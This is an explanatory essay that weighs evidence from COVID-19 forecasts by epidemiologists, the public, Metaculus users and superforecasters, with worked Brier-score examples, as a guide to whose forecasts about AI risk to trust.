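# COVID-19 forecasts by experts and practised forecasters as evidence about whose AI forecasts to trust

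## Which groups are being compared, and how are their forecasts scored?

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists, members of the public and people who regularly make forecasts all made numerical predictions, such as how many people in a country would die by the end of the year. The outcomes were known within weeks or months, so anyone could check whose forecasts had come closest. People who argue about artificial intelligence still cite the results because their own field has no comparable ones. Subject experts and superforecasters (people picked for their record in forecasting contests) differ by roughly a factor of ten in their estimates of the danger AI poses to human survival, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), and nobody can yet score either side. The best-known attempt to ask both groups the same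 questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its organisers are still waiting for the questions about 2030 to resolve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

COVID-19 forecasts are therefore one of the few sources of evidence about which group to believe. How useful that evidence is depends on whom the researchers counted as an expert, whom they counted as a forecaster, and how they combined many people's forecasts into one.

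### The groups

An expert is someone who works or trained in the field they are forecasting, but studies apply that definition differently. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) used 140 UK residents who responded on social media and gave their occupation as epidemiologist, statistician, mathematical modeller, virologist or clinician. Sixty-five were statisticians and only 19 were epidemiologists. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) asked only people who model infectious disease. *Chimeric forecasting*, a project that merged human forecasts with computer models, invited 16 people who had several years' experience of studying or modelling infectious disease and had kept up with the COVID-19 literature. A hospital doctor would count as an expert in the first study but probably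 not in the other two. Recchia and colleagues note that they did not study the much smaller group of scientists who advise governments directly, who are harder to reach.

Laypeople are members of the public with no subject training or forecasting practice. Recchia and colleagues recruited 2,086 of them, about half through an online survey platform and the rest through a panel company.

A practised forecaster is someone who regularly makes probability forecasts, in any field, that are later scored. Many use Metaculus, a public platform that combines its users' predictions into one community forecast, or Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site open to anyone.

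Superforecasters are practised forecasters with exceptional records. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. Between 2011 and 2015 it was one of five university groups competing in forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. The groups predicted hundreds of events of the kind intelligence analysts worry about, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or the gap between Spanish and German bond yields (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). The Good Judgment Project won every year. It recruited and trained volunteers, and after each season it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. Good Judgment Inc. now sells superforecasters' forecasts. It has since added the top handful of people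 from its public site, Good Judgment Open, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which announced a contract under which the company published pandemic forecasts. The company's superforecasters and the public site's open crowd are different groups, and a good result for one is no evidence of a good result for the other.

### Four comparisons that people run together

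Recchia and colleagues asked whether experts forecast better than the public. Their survey had no group of practised forecasters, so we can't draw conclusions about superforecasters from it.

There is little dispute that practised forecasters do better than the public. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb, technicalities and Yagudin (2022) were 99% confident of this and called it almost trivial, since people who forecast for fun follow the news more closely and try harder. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were also unrepresentative of the public. The project recruited them largely through professional societies, research institutes and alumni associations, and required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests before they started.

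For AI, the important question is whether practised forecasters do better than experts. When technicalities and Yagudin looked for studies of this, they found surprisingly few, and many were poorly documented.

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies that compared COVID-19 forecasts by human crowds and computer models, one in Germany and Poland and one in the United Kingdom. The crowds tended to predict cases better than the models, but they predicted deaths worse than the models' combined forecast. The pattern was the same when the researchers kept only the forecasts of self-declared experts. Outperforming an epidemiological model doesn't show that a crowd would outperform epidemiologists, who may disagree with the model's output.

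### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Calibration can also be measured with ranges. Recchia and colleagues asked each person four questions, and for each one the person gave a lower and an upper number that should have a 75% chance of having the truth between them. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the truth three times out of four on average. If someone's ranges contain it less often over many questions, the ranges are too narrow and the person is overconfident.

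In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, gave an early example of bad calibration. He tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain in June every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Brier's paper introduced a score that reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. The score is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for the answer that happened, 0 for the others). It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer.

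Suppose a question has three possible answers and a forecaster gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. If the first happens, the score is

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

If the third happens, it is

(0 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.2)² + (1 − 0.1)² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34.

Someone who knew nothing and gave each answer a third would score 0.67 in either case.

Brier's rule squares the errors so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A simpler rule would score forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses that rule as its example of one that looks fair but is not "proper", meaning that an honest forecast may not have the best expected score. A forecaster who believes three answers have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% can expect a score of 0.54 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming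 to be certain of the first answer. Under Brier's rule, where lower scores are better, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.46 and the false one 0.60.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares good forecasters with very good ones on this scale, using their combined forecasts on 136 questions from the last season of the IARPA tournament. Teams of superforecasters (139 people) scored 0.156, and teams of ordinary volunteers (430 people) scored 0.203. Forecasting researchers would call the superforecasters "23% better", meaning that their Brier score was 23% lower, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains. The two groups were almost equally well calibrated. The superforecasters scored better because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

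A Brier score means little on its own because it depends partly on how hard the questions were. A forecaster who always gives the local average chance of rain scores 0.50 where it rains on half of all days, but 0.18 where it rains one day in ten. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score without having more skill, because rain is easier to predict there. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different events. (MacKay also halves the score and flips its sign, a common variation that can mislead people who copy numbers between papers.) Only a head-to-head comparison avoids the problem of differing questions, because both groups answer the same ones at the same time, and the researchers combine and score their answers in the same way.

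### Why a crowd beats most of its members

The requirement people most often overlook is to combine answers in the same way. Averaging forecasts can improve the score even when nobody has learned anything new. Suppose two yes-or-no questions both turn out "yes". One forecaster said 90% on the first and 50% on the second, and another said 50% and then 90%. Each scores 0.02 on one question and 0.50 on the other, an average of 0.26 (lower is better). The average of their forecasts is 70% on both questions, which scores 0.18 each time, 31% better than either person.

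MacKay shows that this result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Because of the way proper scores curve, the average forecast scores better than the average of the members' scores whenever the members disagree. It may not beat the best member on any one question, but it often does over many questions, since few people are best every time. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), 562 volunteers forecast 61 questions about infectious disease, and the crowd's combined forecast outperformed every individual.

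Mellers and colleagues report that averaging works mainly by cancelling noise, because one person's random overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It cannot cancel a mistake that everybody shares. The Good Judgment Project did more than average its forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records; in the last season, the most accurate member of the ordinary teams counted for about 16 times as much as the middle-ranked one. It then "extremized" the combined forecast by pushing it away from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%. The reasoning is that if several people lean the same way based on different information, their pooled evidence is stronger than any of them thinks.

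So researchers should never compare one group's aggregate forecast with the forecasts of individuals from another group. In the two-question example, this comparison would show a 31% advantage between two equally skilled groups. Comparing a sophisticated aggregate with a crude one causes a similar but smaller error.

### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

Superforecasters owe much of their reputation to a comparison with this flaw. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the IARPA project, wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the typical intelligence analyst, even though the analysts had access to intercepted communications and other classified material. The column named no study, but people later attributed the figure to an unpublished analysis by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme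 manager, and colleagues. It covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and the project's score was about 0.15, 34.7% lower than the analysts' 0.23. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment Inc., note that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when the column appeared, so Ignatius cannot have seen the full result. They say they do not know what he was shown.

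The analysts in Goldstein's data traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where a contract's price serves as the crowd's probability. The market ran on a classified network, used points instead of money, and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its lifetime (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). Goldstein and colleagues compared it with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate formula, "All Surveys Logit", which uses weighting and extremizing. They chose that formula after seeing how all the candidates had performed. In response to concern about this choice, they replied that several other formulas came within 2% of it.

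The pool of forecasters mixed superforecasters with a far larger number of regular volunteers. In their review, technicalities and Yagudin at first repeated the usual description of the whole pool as superforecasters, then corrected it after a reader objected and Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. The analysts may also not have been experts on what they were forecasting. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, argued in reply to the review that analysts specialise but the questions covered the whole world, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble.

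The Good Judgment Project also ran prediction markets, and comparing those with the analysts' market is a fairer test. In the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin put the project's advantage in that comparison at about 10%, which was not statistically significant. The plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The project's volunteers were therefore a third better than the professionals, slightly better, or worse, depending on how their forecasts were combined.

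People who use the 10% figure tend to miss that it compares the analysts with ordinary practised forecasters. The project's markets that season contained no superforecasters, who were all working in their own teams. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler argue indirectly that superforecasters also outperform the analysts. The following year, superforecasters had their own market, which performed about as well as All Surveys Logit on the same questions, and All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts by 34.7% the year before. The inference is reasonable and makes some advantage for superforecasters over the analysts likely, but it combines results from two years with different questions and treats "no significant difference" as if it meant "equal". Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that they have no directly comparable data on superforecasters and the analysts' market.

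## Did experts forecast the pandemic better than the public?

The experts did better than the public on all four questions that Recchia and colleagues asked, but their lead varied widely and their own forecasts were poor. The survey ran in the UK from 7 to 12 April 2020, though a few experts replied late. Participants estimated how many people in the UK would have died of COVID-19 by the end of that year, how many would have caught it, and how many of every 1,000 infected people would have died, both in the UK and worldwide. "Infected" meant everyone who caught the virus, tested or not. For each question, participants gave a best guess and then their 75% range.

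Some laypeople's comments suggested they had found the instructions hard to follow, so the researchers made their main comparison with the 524 laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The table gives each group's median, or middle, answer.

| Question | Experts | High-numeracy laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by 31 December 2020 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
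| UK infections by 31 December 2020 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million (estimate) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 (estimate) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 (estimate) |

(The University of Cambridge press release on the study gives 25,000 as the non-experts' forecast of deaths, but that is the high-numeracy group's figure.)

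Experts, high-numeracy laypeople and the lay sample as a whole all expected far fewer deaths and infections than the UK had. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5 on deaths and 3.2 on infections. For high-numeracy laypeople the factors were 3.3 and 8, and for the whole lay sample 3.8 and 26. The public also thought the virus was much deadlier than it was. They may have been thinking of confirmed cases, which leave out most mild infections. That would explain both the low infection forecasts and the high estimates of the death rate, but respondents weren't asked how they reached their answers.

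The ranges were too narrow in every group: on every question, fewer than 75% of them contained the outcome.

| Share of 75% ranges containing the outcome | Experts | High-numeracy laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

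Among people who answered everything clearly, the experts' ranges contained the outcome on an average of 1.8 of the four questions, compared with 0.7 for high-numeracy laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople. A perfectly calibrated group would average 3. Exactly three ranges were right for 22% of experts, 4% of high-numeracy laypeople and 2% of all laypeople. Even in a perfectly calibrated group, only 42% of people would get exactly three right if the questions were independent.

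Recchia and colleagues also merged each group's ranges into one aggregate forecast. They spread 75% of each person's probability evenly inside the range and the other 25% just outside it, then averaged across people. They scored the aggregates with a rule that gives lower (better) scores to forecasts that put most of their probability close to the outcome. The experts' aggregate scored 22% lower than the high-numeracy laypeople's on deaths, 10% lower on infections, and 72% and 83% lower on the two fatality rates. The paper's very small p-values for these scores overstate the strength of the evidence, because they come from drawing random samples from the same aggregates 100 times and don't account for chance differences in who answered the survey.

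### Where the "true" number of infections came from

Deaths were the only outcome that anyone had counted. For infections, Recchia and colleagues started from the official total of 75,346 people who had died within 28 days of a positive test. They divided it by an estimate of the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, from researchers at Imperial College London. That rate was 1.18%:

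75,346 ÷ 0.0118 ≈ 6,385,000 infections.

The "true" answer to the question about the UK fatality rate is the same 1.18%, written as 11.8 per 1,000, so two of the four answers depend on one estimate. If that estimate is too high, the infection figure is too low. The worldwide rate isn't independent either, because it combines the Imperial team's estimates for each age group with the age distribution of the world's population.

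*COVID-19 Infection Fatality Ratio* (Brazeau, Verity and colleagues, 2020) obtained the 1.18% by comparing deaths in England with an antibody survey from June and July 2020. The 95% interval ran from 0.99% to 1.34%, which would put UK infections between 5.6 and 7.6 million. Some people lose their antibodies after an infection and then test negative. Allowing for this lowered the estimate to 1.04%, or 7.2 million infections. The journal version, *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* (2022), kept the main figure of 1.18% but changed the adjusted one to 1.07%.

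The Imperial rate for England includes probable COVID-19 deaths among people who were never tested, but the 75,346 deaths do not, so dividing them by that rate gives too few infections. The rate also describes the first wave, and Brazeau and colleagues excluded surveys after 1 August 2020 because new treatments might have changed it. If treatment made the disease less deadly that autumn, the real number of infections was higher still.

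The experts still came closest. Their median of 4 million is the nearest of the three for any true figure above 2.4 million. Their median for the UK fatality rate is the nearest unless the real rate was above about 20 per 1,000, which is well outside the Imperial interval. The share of ranges that contained the outcome is less certain, because a different estimate of the outcome would move it into some ranges and out of others.

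### How much the survey's weaknesses matter

The experts were a convenience sample. They chose to answer questions about their own subject, while the laypeople came across the same questions as part of a longer survey. Neither group had much incentive to be accurate, but the experts may have taken more care. More of the experts were male (75%, compared with about half of the laypeople), and they were slightly younger. After adjusting for age and gender, Recchia and colleagues still found that the experts made smaller errors on every question. When they compared the experts with only the high-numeracy laypeople, making the same adjustment, the experts' advantage on infections was no longer statistically significant.

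Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may also have done well on the fatality rates because they had already seen preliminary estimates of them. The scores fit this explanation, since the experts' lead was by far the largest on those two questions. They argue that knowing where to find reliable data is part of expertise. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants to know whose numbers to use, but it is less helpful for judging whether experts can foresee what nobody has measured yet. The deaths question is better evidence of that. The experts' median was only 5,000 higher than that of numerate laypeople, and both were more than 45,000 too low. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers measured errors in numbers of deaths (p = 0.03) but not when they measured them as ratios (p = 0.07).

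Other surveys had similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a survey of the German public from mid-March 2020. Within 16 days, Germany had had more deaths than the median respondent expected by the end of the year. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a UK survey from the same month, found that healthcare workers predicted better than other people but still underestimated the pandemic.

The evidence that the experts were overconfident is weaker than the evidence that they beat the public. People gave their best guess before their range, and earlier research has found that this order keeps ranges close to the guess, so it may have made both groups look more overconfident than they were. Recchia and colleagues reply that the gap between the groups was too large for a different order to remove. This is probably right, but the experts' own scores could still exaggerate their overconfidence.

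A more serious problem is that a proper test of calibration needs many separate events, and everyone was forecasting the same pandemic. Suppose all 140 experts had given the same well-founded 75% range for deaths. There would still have been a one in four chance of the outcome falling outside it, which would have given the group a hit rate of 0% even though its confidence was justified. The four questions were also closely related, so anyone who was too optimistic about infections was likely to be too optimistic about deaths.

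Even so, research on other subjects makes overconfidence the likelier explanation. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lin and Bier of 27 studies in which professionals gave about 5,000 ranges on problems in their own fields. The ranges should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but the average was lower in all 27 studies. Published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak tended to be too pessimistic, unlike those for COVID-19. Only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" scenarios were still too pessimistic. The common fault is therefore overly narrow ranges rather than optimism.

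Incentives also seem to affect calibration. Mandel and Barnes examined more than 3,500 forecasts from intelligence reports and found that the analysts were underconfident, possibly because they have to answer for their mistakes. Tetlock found that the political experts whom journalists interviewed most tended to be more overconfident than their colleagues. If the same is true of experts on epidemics, the forecasts that reach the public may be worse calibrated than those in the survey.

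### Would better-chosen experts have done better?

Few of the UK experts were epidemiologists. Recchia and colleagues reply that a stricter choice of experts would, if anything, have widened the gap between experts and the public. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how well specialists forecast. McAndrew and Reich provide some evidence from the United States, where 41 infectious-disease modellers answered weekly surveys from February to May 2020. Their study had no lay group for comparison.

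In the survey of 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers predicted how many cases the US would have confirmed by each of the next two Sundays, and how many people would die by the end of the year. The survey team combined their answers into forecasts with 80% intervals.

| Forecast of 16–17 March 2020 | 80% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed US cases by 22 March | 7,061–24,180 | 33,404 |
| Confirmed US cases by 29 March | 10,500–81,500 | 139,061 |
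| US deaths in 2020 | 19,000–1.2 million | 336,802 or 379,705, depending on the source |

Both case counts were above the intervals. The count for 29 March was also higher than the largest number that 15 of the 18 modellers had given. Yet the forecast for deaths, more than nine months ahead, contained the outcome. (Recchia and colleagues print the lower end of that interval as 195,000, which is also the central estimate and must be a misprint. A trade-press article from the time, Managed Healthcare Executive's *100,000–200,000 COVID-19 Deaths. Where Does That Estimate Come From?* (2020), gives 19,000.)

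The modellers deserve only moderate credit for the deaths forecast, because the top of the interval was about 60 times the bottom. But the forecast was more useful than that width suggests. When the US had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the aggregate gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. A computer model the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The wording of the question may have held the modellers' numbers down. According to McAndrew, in *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*, the question began with the statement that seasonal flu had killed between 11,000 and 95,000 Americans a year.

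McAndrew and Reich judge the short-term forecasts more favourably than the March misses suggest. The 90% intervals for cases at the end of the same week contained the outcome in all 13 surveys, and McAndrew and Reich suggest that these intervals may have been too wide. This record is compatible with the miss for 22 March if that day's count was above the 80% interval but inside the 90% one. It also doesn't cover forecasts two weeks ahead.

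The modellers' 13 out of 13 is the record of their combined forecast, not of their individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree produces a wide interval, even if each person's own range is narrow. Recchia and colleagues counted how often individuals' ranges were right, so comparing their 36–57% with the modellers' 13 out of 13 doesn't show that specialists are better calibrated. McAndrew and Reich compared individual modellers with an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who, on questions about cases and deaths, treated every number between the group's lowest and highest answers as equally likely. In each of the first five surveys, the median modeller's forecast of that week's cases scored worse than the unskilled forecaster's. On deaths by the end of the year, the median modeller scored better every time.

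The modellers' early case forecasts were also consistently too low. In the first four surveys, their central forecast of cases at the end of the week was on average 51% below the count. Their accuracy improved after 9 March, when the survey team began telling them how their previous forecasts had turned out. They probably also underestimated how far the virus had already spread. Their central estimates implied that tests had detected between 6% and 16% of infections, which matched the computer models of the time. In most reconstructions from 2021, the number of infections in early March 2020 was hundreds of times the estimates from the modellers and those models.

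### Laypeople without forecasting practice

The UK survey included no practised forecasters, and Recchia and colleagues write that they "certainly would not conclude" that experts without forecasting training would outperform large groups of practised non-experts. They note that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were exceptionally well calibrated, which the project credited partly to training, teamwork and incentives for accuracy. They also cite an early Metaculus analysis in which its users appeared to have outperformed infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions.

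## Did superforecasters and Metaculus do better than the experts?

In spring 2020, Metaculus users and a panel of infectious-disease modellers answered some of the same questions about the next few weeks of the US epidemic, and the Metaculus users did better on most of them. The modellers predicted more accurately how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. There is less evidence about superforecasters. Their best-known COVID-19 forecast was badly wrong, and the most detailed account of their successes comes from the company that sells their forecasts.

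### The 200,000-case question

In late January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) had reported 2,798 cases of the new coronavirus, Good Judgment asked how many it would have reported by 20 March. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) offered five answers, the highest being "More than 200,000". The WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

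On 20 February the superforecasters gave "more than 200,000" a 3% chance, and two weeks later they saw no reason to change their minds, according to Winton Centre's *New blog*. This figure comes from commentators and not from Good Judgment itself, but Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a bulletin from a political-risk consultancy, makes it credible. In early March the superforecasters' probability for 100,000–200,000 cases peaked at 96%, which left at most 4% for anything higher. By 13 March, just after the WHO had declared a pandemic, they gave 86% to 100,000–200,000 and 13% to more than 200,000. The Brier score of that forecast is

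(1 − 0.13)² + (0 − 0.86)² + (0 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.76 + 0.74 + 0.00 = 1.50.

Only two answers were still possible by then, so someone who gave each 50% would have scored 0.50. The early March forecast scores at least 1.84, close to the worst possible score of 2.

The forecast of 13 March is the harder one to excuse. The WHO had reported 125,288 cases the day before, about 7,000 more than on the previous day. Eurasia Group estimated that the count would reach about 190,000 by 20 March "at this rate", and warned that faster growth could easily take it past 200,000. But epidemics tend to grow by a percentage each day, not by a fixed number. Adding 7,000 cases to about 118,000 is growth of 5.9%, and eight more days of that gives

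125,288 × 1.059⁸ ≈ 198,000.

Growth of 6.0% a day would have been enough to reach 200,000. Growth was also speeding up, since the count had risen by only about 5,000 (4.4%) the day before. A single day's growth is a noisy guide, and the count depended on testing as well as on the virus, which is a reason to put the chance near a half rather than at 13%.

The people who wrote the questions also underestimated the pandemic. On 21 February, when the WHO had reported about 2,000 deaths, the public site Good Judgment Open asked how many the WHO would report by 1 June (*How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)*, 2020). The highest answer available was "More than 5,500", and the count had passed 5,500 by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline.

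Commentators drew different conclusions from the 200,000-case question. Law (2020), in the *Time* article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, counted it as a success because in early February the superforecasters had predicted 100,000–200,000 cases, and the world reached 200,000 only a day before the deadline. That was a good rough guess at the size of the outbreak, but it failed as a probability forecast because nearly all the probability was on the wrong answer. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran the UK survey of experts and the public, discussed the question in a notice introducing a blog post by the writer Michael Blastland. It argued that if the best forecasters could give the right answer only a 3% chance, everyone should be less sure of themselves.

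Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, on Slate Star Codex, blamed people's decisions more than their forecasts. The superforecasters missed the pandemic, and so did the stock market, which hit a record high on 12 February. Alexander concluded that predicting the pandemic's scale in mid-February was very hard. He thought the real mistake was hearing "probably not a disaster" and doing nothing, when even a 10% chance of catastrophe justified strong precautions.

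That criticism is fair to make of journalists and officials who never asked for a probability, but it gives the superforecasters too much credit. Alexander imagines a sensible person who consults prediction markets and experts, hears 10% or 20%, and acts. Someone who asked the superforecasters on 20 February about the chance of 200,000 cases would have heard 3%. That might still have justified cheap precautions, but it makes a much weaker case for closing schools than 10% or 20% would.

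One miss can't show that superforecasters are badly calibrated, or that experts would have done better. Modellers surveyed in mid-March also expected far fewer US cases than the country had confirmed days later. Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of Good Judgment, told Law that experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but might be slower to adapt as the crisis developed. Such warnings are hard to score because they rarely come with a probability. The Institute for Progress credits an anonymous Metaculus user with one of the earliest warnings, but that warning is hard to score for the same reason, and one user's warning is different from the community's forecast.

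### Metaculus against the modellers

On 20 April 2020, Metaculus began asking its users questions from McAndrew and Reich's weekly survey of infectious-disease modellers. After four surveys, Metaculus compared the two groups on the eight questions that had a clear answer by then. Four were multiple-choice, and forecasters divided their probability among the possible answers.

| Multiple-choice question | Modellers' Brier score | Metaculus' Brier score |
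|---|---|---|
| US cases by 3 May | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| US cases by 10 May | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| A question from the fourth survey | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| A question from the first survey | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.30 |

Metaculus users scored better (lower) on all four questions. They gave the correct range a 43% probability on the first question and 63% on the second, while the modellers gave it 27% and 24%. A second table in the same analysis lists the modellers' score on the question from the fourth survey as 0.77 instead of 0.67. Using 0.77 would raise their average to 0.69, so the discrepancy matters little.

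The modellers probably lost these questions because their combined forecast, which seems to have been centred in about the right place, was spread over too many ranges. According to McAndrew and Reich, from mid-March onwards the middle of that forecast for cases at the end of the week differed from the count by an average of 2.5%, though misses in opposite directions may partly cancel out in that average. The modellers' 90% intervals always contained the outcome.

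On the other four questions, forecasters predicted a number.

| Numerical question | Outcome | Modellers' median (error) | Metaculus median (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths by 9 May | 72,527 | 69,945 (3.6%) | 63,700 (12.2%) |
| Illinois deaths by 9 May | 3,349 | 2,784 (16.9%) | 2,570 (23.3%) |
| Louisiana deaths by 9 May | 2,267 | 2,814 (24.1%) | 2,200 (3.0%) |
| Georgia, average new cases a day in the week of 9 May | 659 | 1,044 (58.4%) | 702 (6.5%) |
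| Average error | | 26% | 11% |

Here each group was closer on two questions, and most of the difference between the averages comes from Georgia. Without it, the average errors are 15% for the modellers and 13% for Metaculus. Georgia also seems to have been an unusual question, because McAndrew and Reich report asking the modellers for two forecasts, one if the state kept loosening its restrictions and one if it didn't. If the 1,044 is the forecast for continued loosening, the modellers may have gone wrong mainly by overestimating the effect of reopening.

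The Metaculus figure for US deaths is also uncertain. The question's page, Metaculus' *LRT 1.2* (2020), shows a median of 68,110 instead of 63,700. That would halve the users' error to 6.1%, which is still larger than the modellers' 3.6%.

Metaculus left out a ninth question, on US cases by 26 April, because its wording was ambiguous. The rules referred to a spreadsheet as it stood at 4 p.m. that day, and some users forecast the previous day's count because they expected the spreadsheet still to show it then. The modellers scored 0.73 on this question and Metaculus 1.10. Metaculus also published averages that include it, 0.73 for the modellers and 0.51 for its users, but these omit the question from the first survey on which its users scored 0.26. Averaging all five questions gives about 0.68 for the modellers and 0.46 for Metaculus. Leaving out the ambiguous question is reasonable, since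 the users' bad score partly reflects a different reading of the rules, but with so few questions, one such decision changes the gap considerably.

Both groups answered the same questions at about the same time, but they differed in size and in how their forecasts were combined. Ninety-eight Metaculus users forecast US deaths by 9 May, while the modellers' surveys averaged fewer than 19 participants, and a bigger crowd cancels out more individual error. McAndrew and Reich gave every modeller equal weight, whereas Metaculus, according to Law, gave more weight to users with better records. If it did so here, some of its lead came from how it combined forecasts. The eight questions also overlapped heavily, since two asked for the same running total of US cases a week apart and three asked about deaths on the same day.

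Later writers have treated the result as firmer than this. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) cite Metaculus as evidence that "crowds of talented engaged amateurs could outperform public health professionals" on short-term COVID-19 questions, though they warn on the same page that forecasting tournaments can mislead policy debates with "horse-race statistics". Leech and Yagudin's Institute for Progress article reports that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts on US cases and deaths. If that refers to this comparison, it is right about cases, but the modellers were closer on US deaths. In a more cautious footnote, Leech and Yagudin conclude that there is too little data comparing experts with generalist forecasters to say confidently which to prefer.

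### Deaths by the end of the year

Metaculus could only score questions that resolved within weeks. A longer-running question, which resolved in January 2021, favoured the modellers. *LRT 1.5* (dan, 2020) asked Metaculus users on 20 and 21 April how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 in 2020. The community forecast from the 81 people who answered was 147,000 deaths, while the actual number was 336,811 by the count Metaculus used.

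McAndrew and Reich asked the modellers the same question five times between mid-March and early May, including on 20 April. The modellers' combined forecasts ranged from 150,000 to more than 250,000. These were too low by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.2, compared with 2.3 for the Metaculus forecast, so the modellers may have been only slightly closer in April. All five of their intervals contained the outcome. Their wide intervals, which hurt them on weekly case counts, helped here because nobody could know in April how the autumn would go.

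This single question isn't enough to establish that experts are better at long-range forecasts. It does show that the period and questions behind Metaculus' early results didn't cover the pandemic's later waves.

### Larger studies

Hypermind, a forecasting company, worked with Johns Hopkins University on a much larger comparison, covering 217 questions about infectious disease. Leech and Yagudin, summarising a talk by Hypermind, report that experienced forecasters did 3% better than experts did on average. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best of all. The experts chose to join a forecasting project, so they may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues, and the forecasters' lead over typical experts could be larger. Leech and Yagudin don't say whether chance could explain the 3% gap, but 217 questions are a better guide to the usual difference than the four multiple-choice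 questions on which Metaculus users' Brier score was 55% lower than the modellers'.

Other large studies compared people with computer models, so they don't show whether forecasters beat experts. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) collected forecasts from 404 users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open between January and June 2021. It compared the crowd's combined forecasts of weekly US cases and deaths with those of an ensemble, which combined up to 48 computer models into a single forecast. The average error on cases was 33.5% for the crowd and 32.8% for the ensemble, and on deaths it was 7% and 10%. With only six forecasts of each kind, that is roughly a draw. The crowd did much worse on the spread of new variants, where its average error was 57%.

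*Chimeric forecasting* used forecasts from the same surveys, so it isn't independent confirmation. It scored whole probability distributions instead of central estimates, and again the combined crowd performed about as well as the combined models. Individual people did slightly worse on average than individual models. The Metaculus crowd included invited infectious-disease experts. Cases and deaths were falling for much of the period, so the result may not apply to a growing epidemic.

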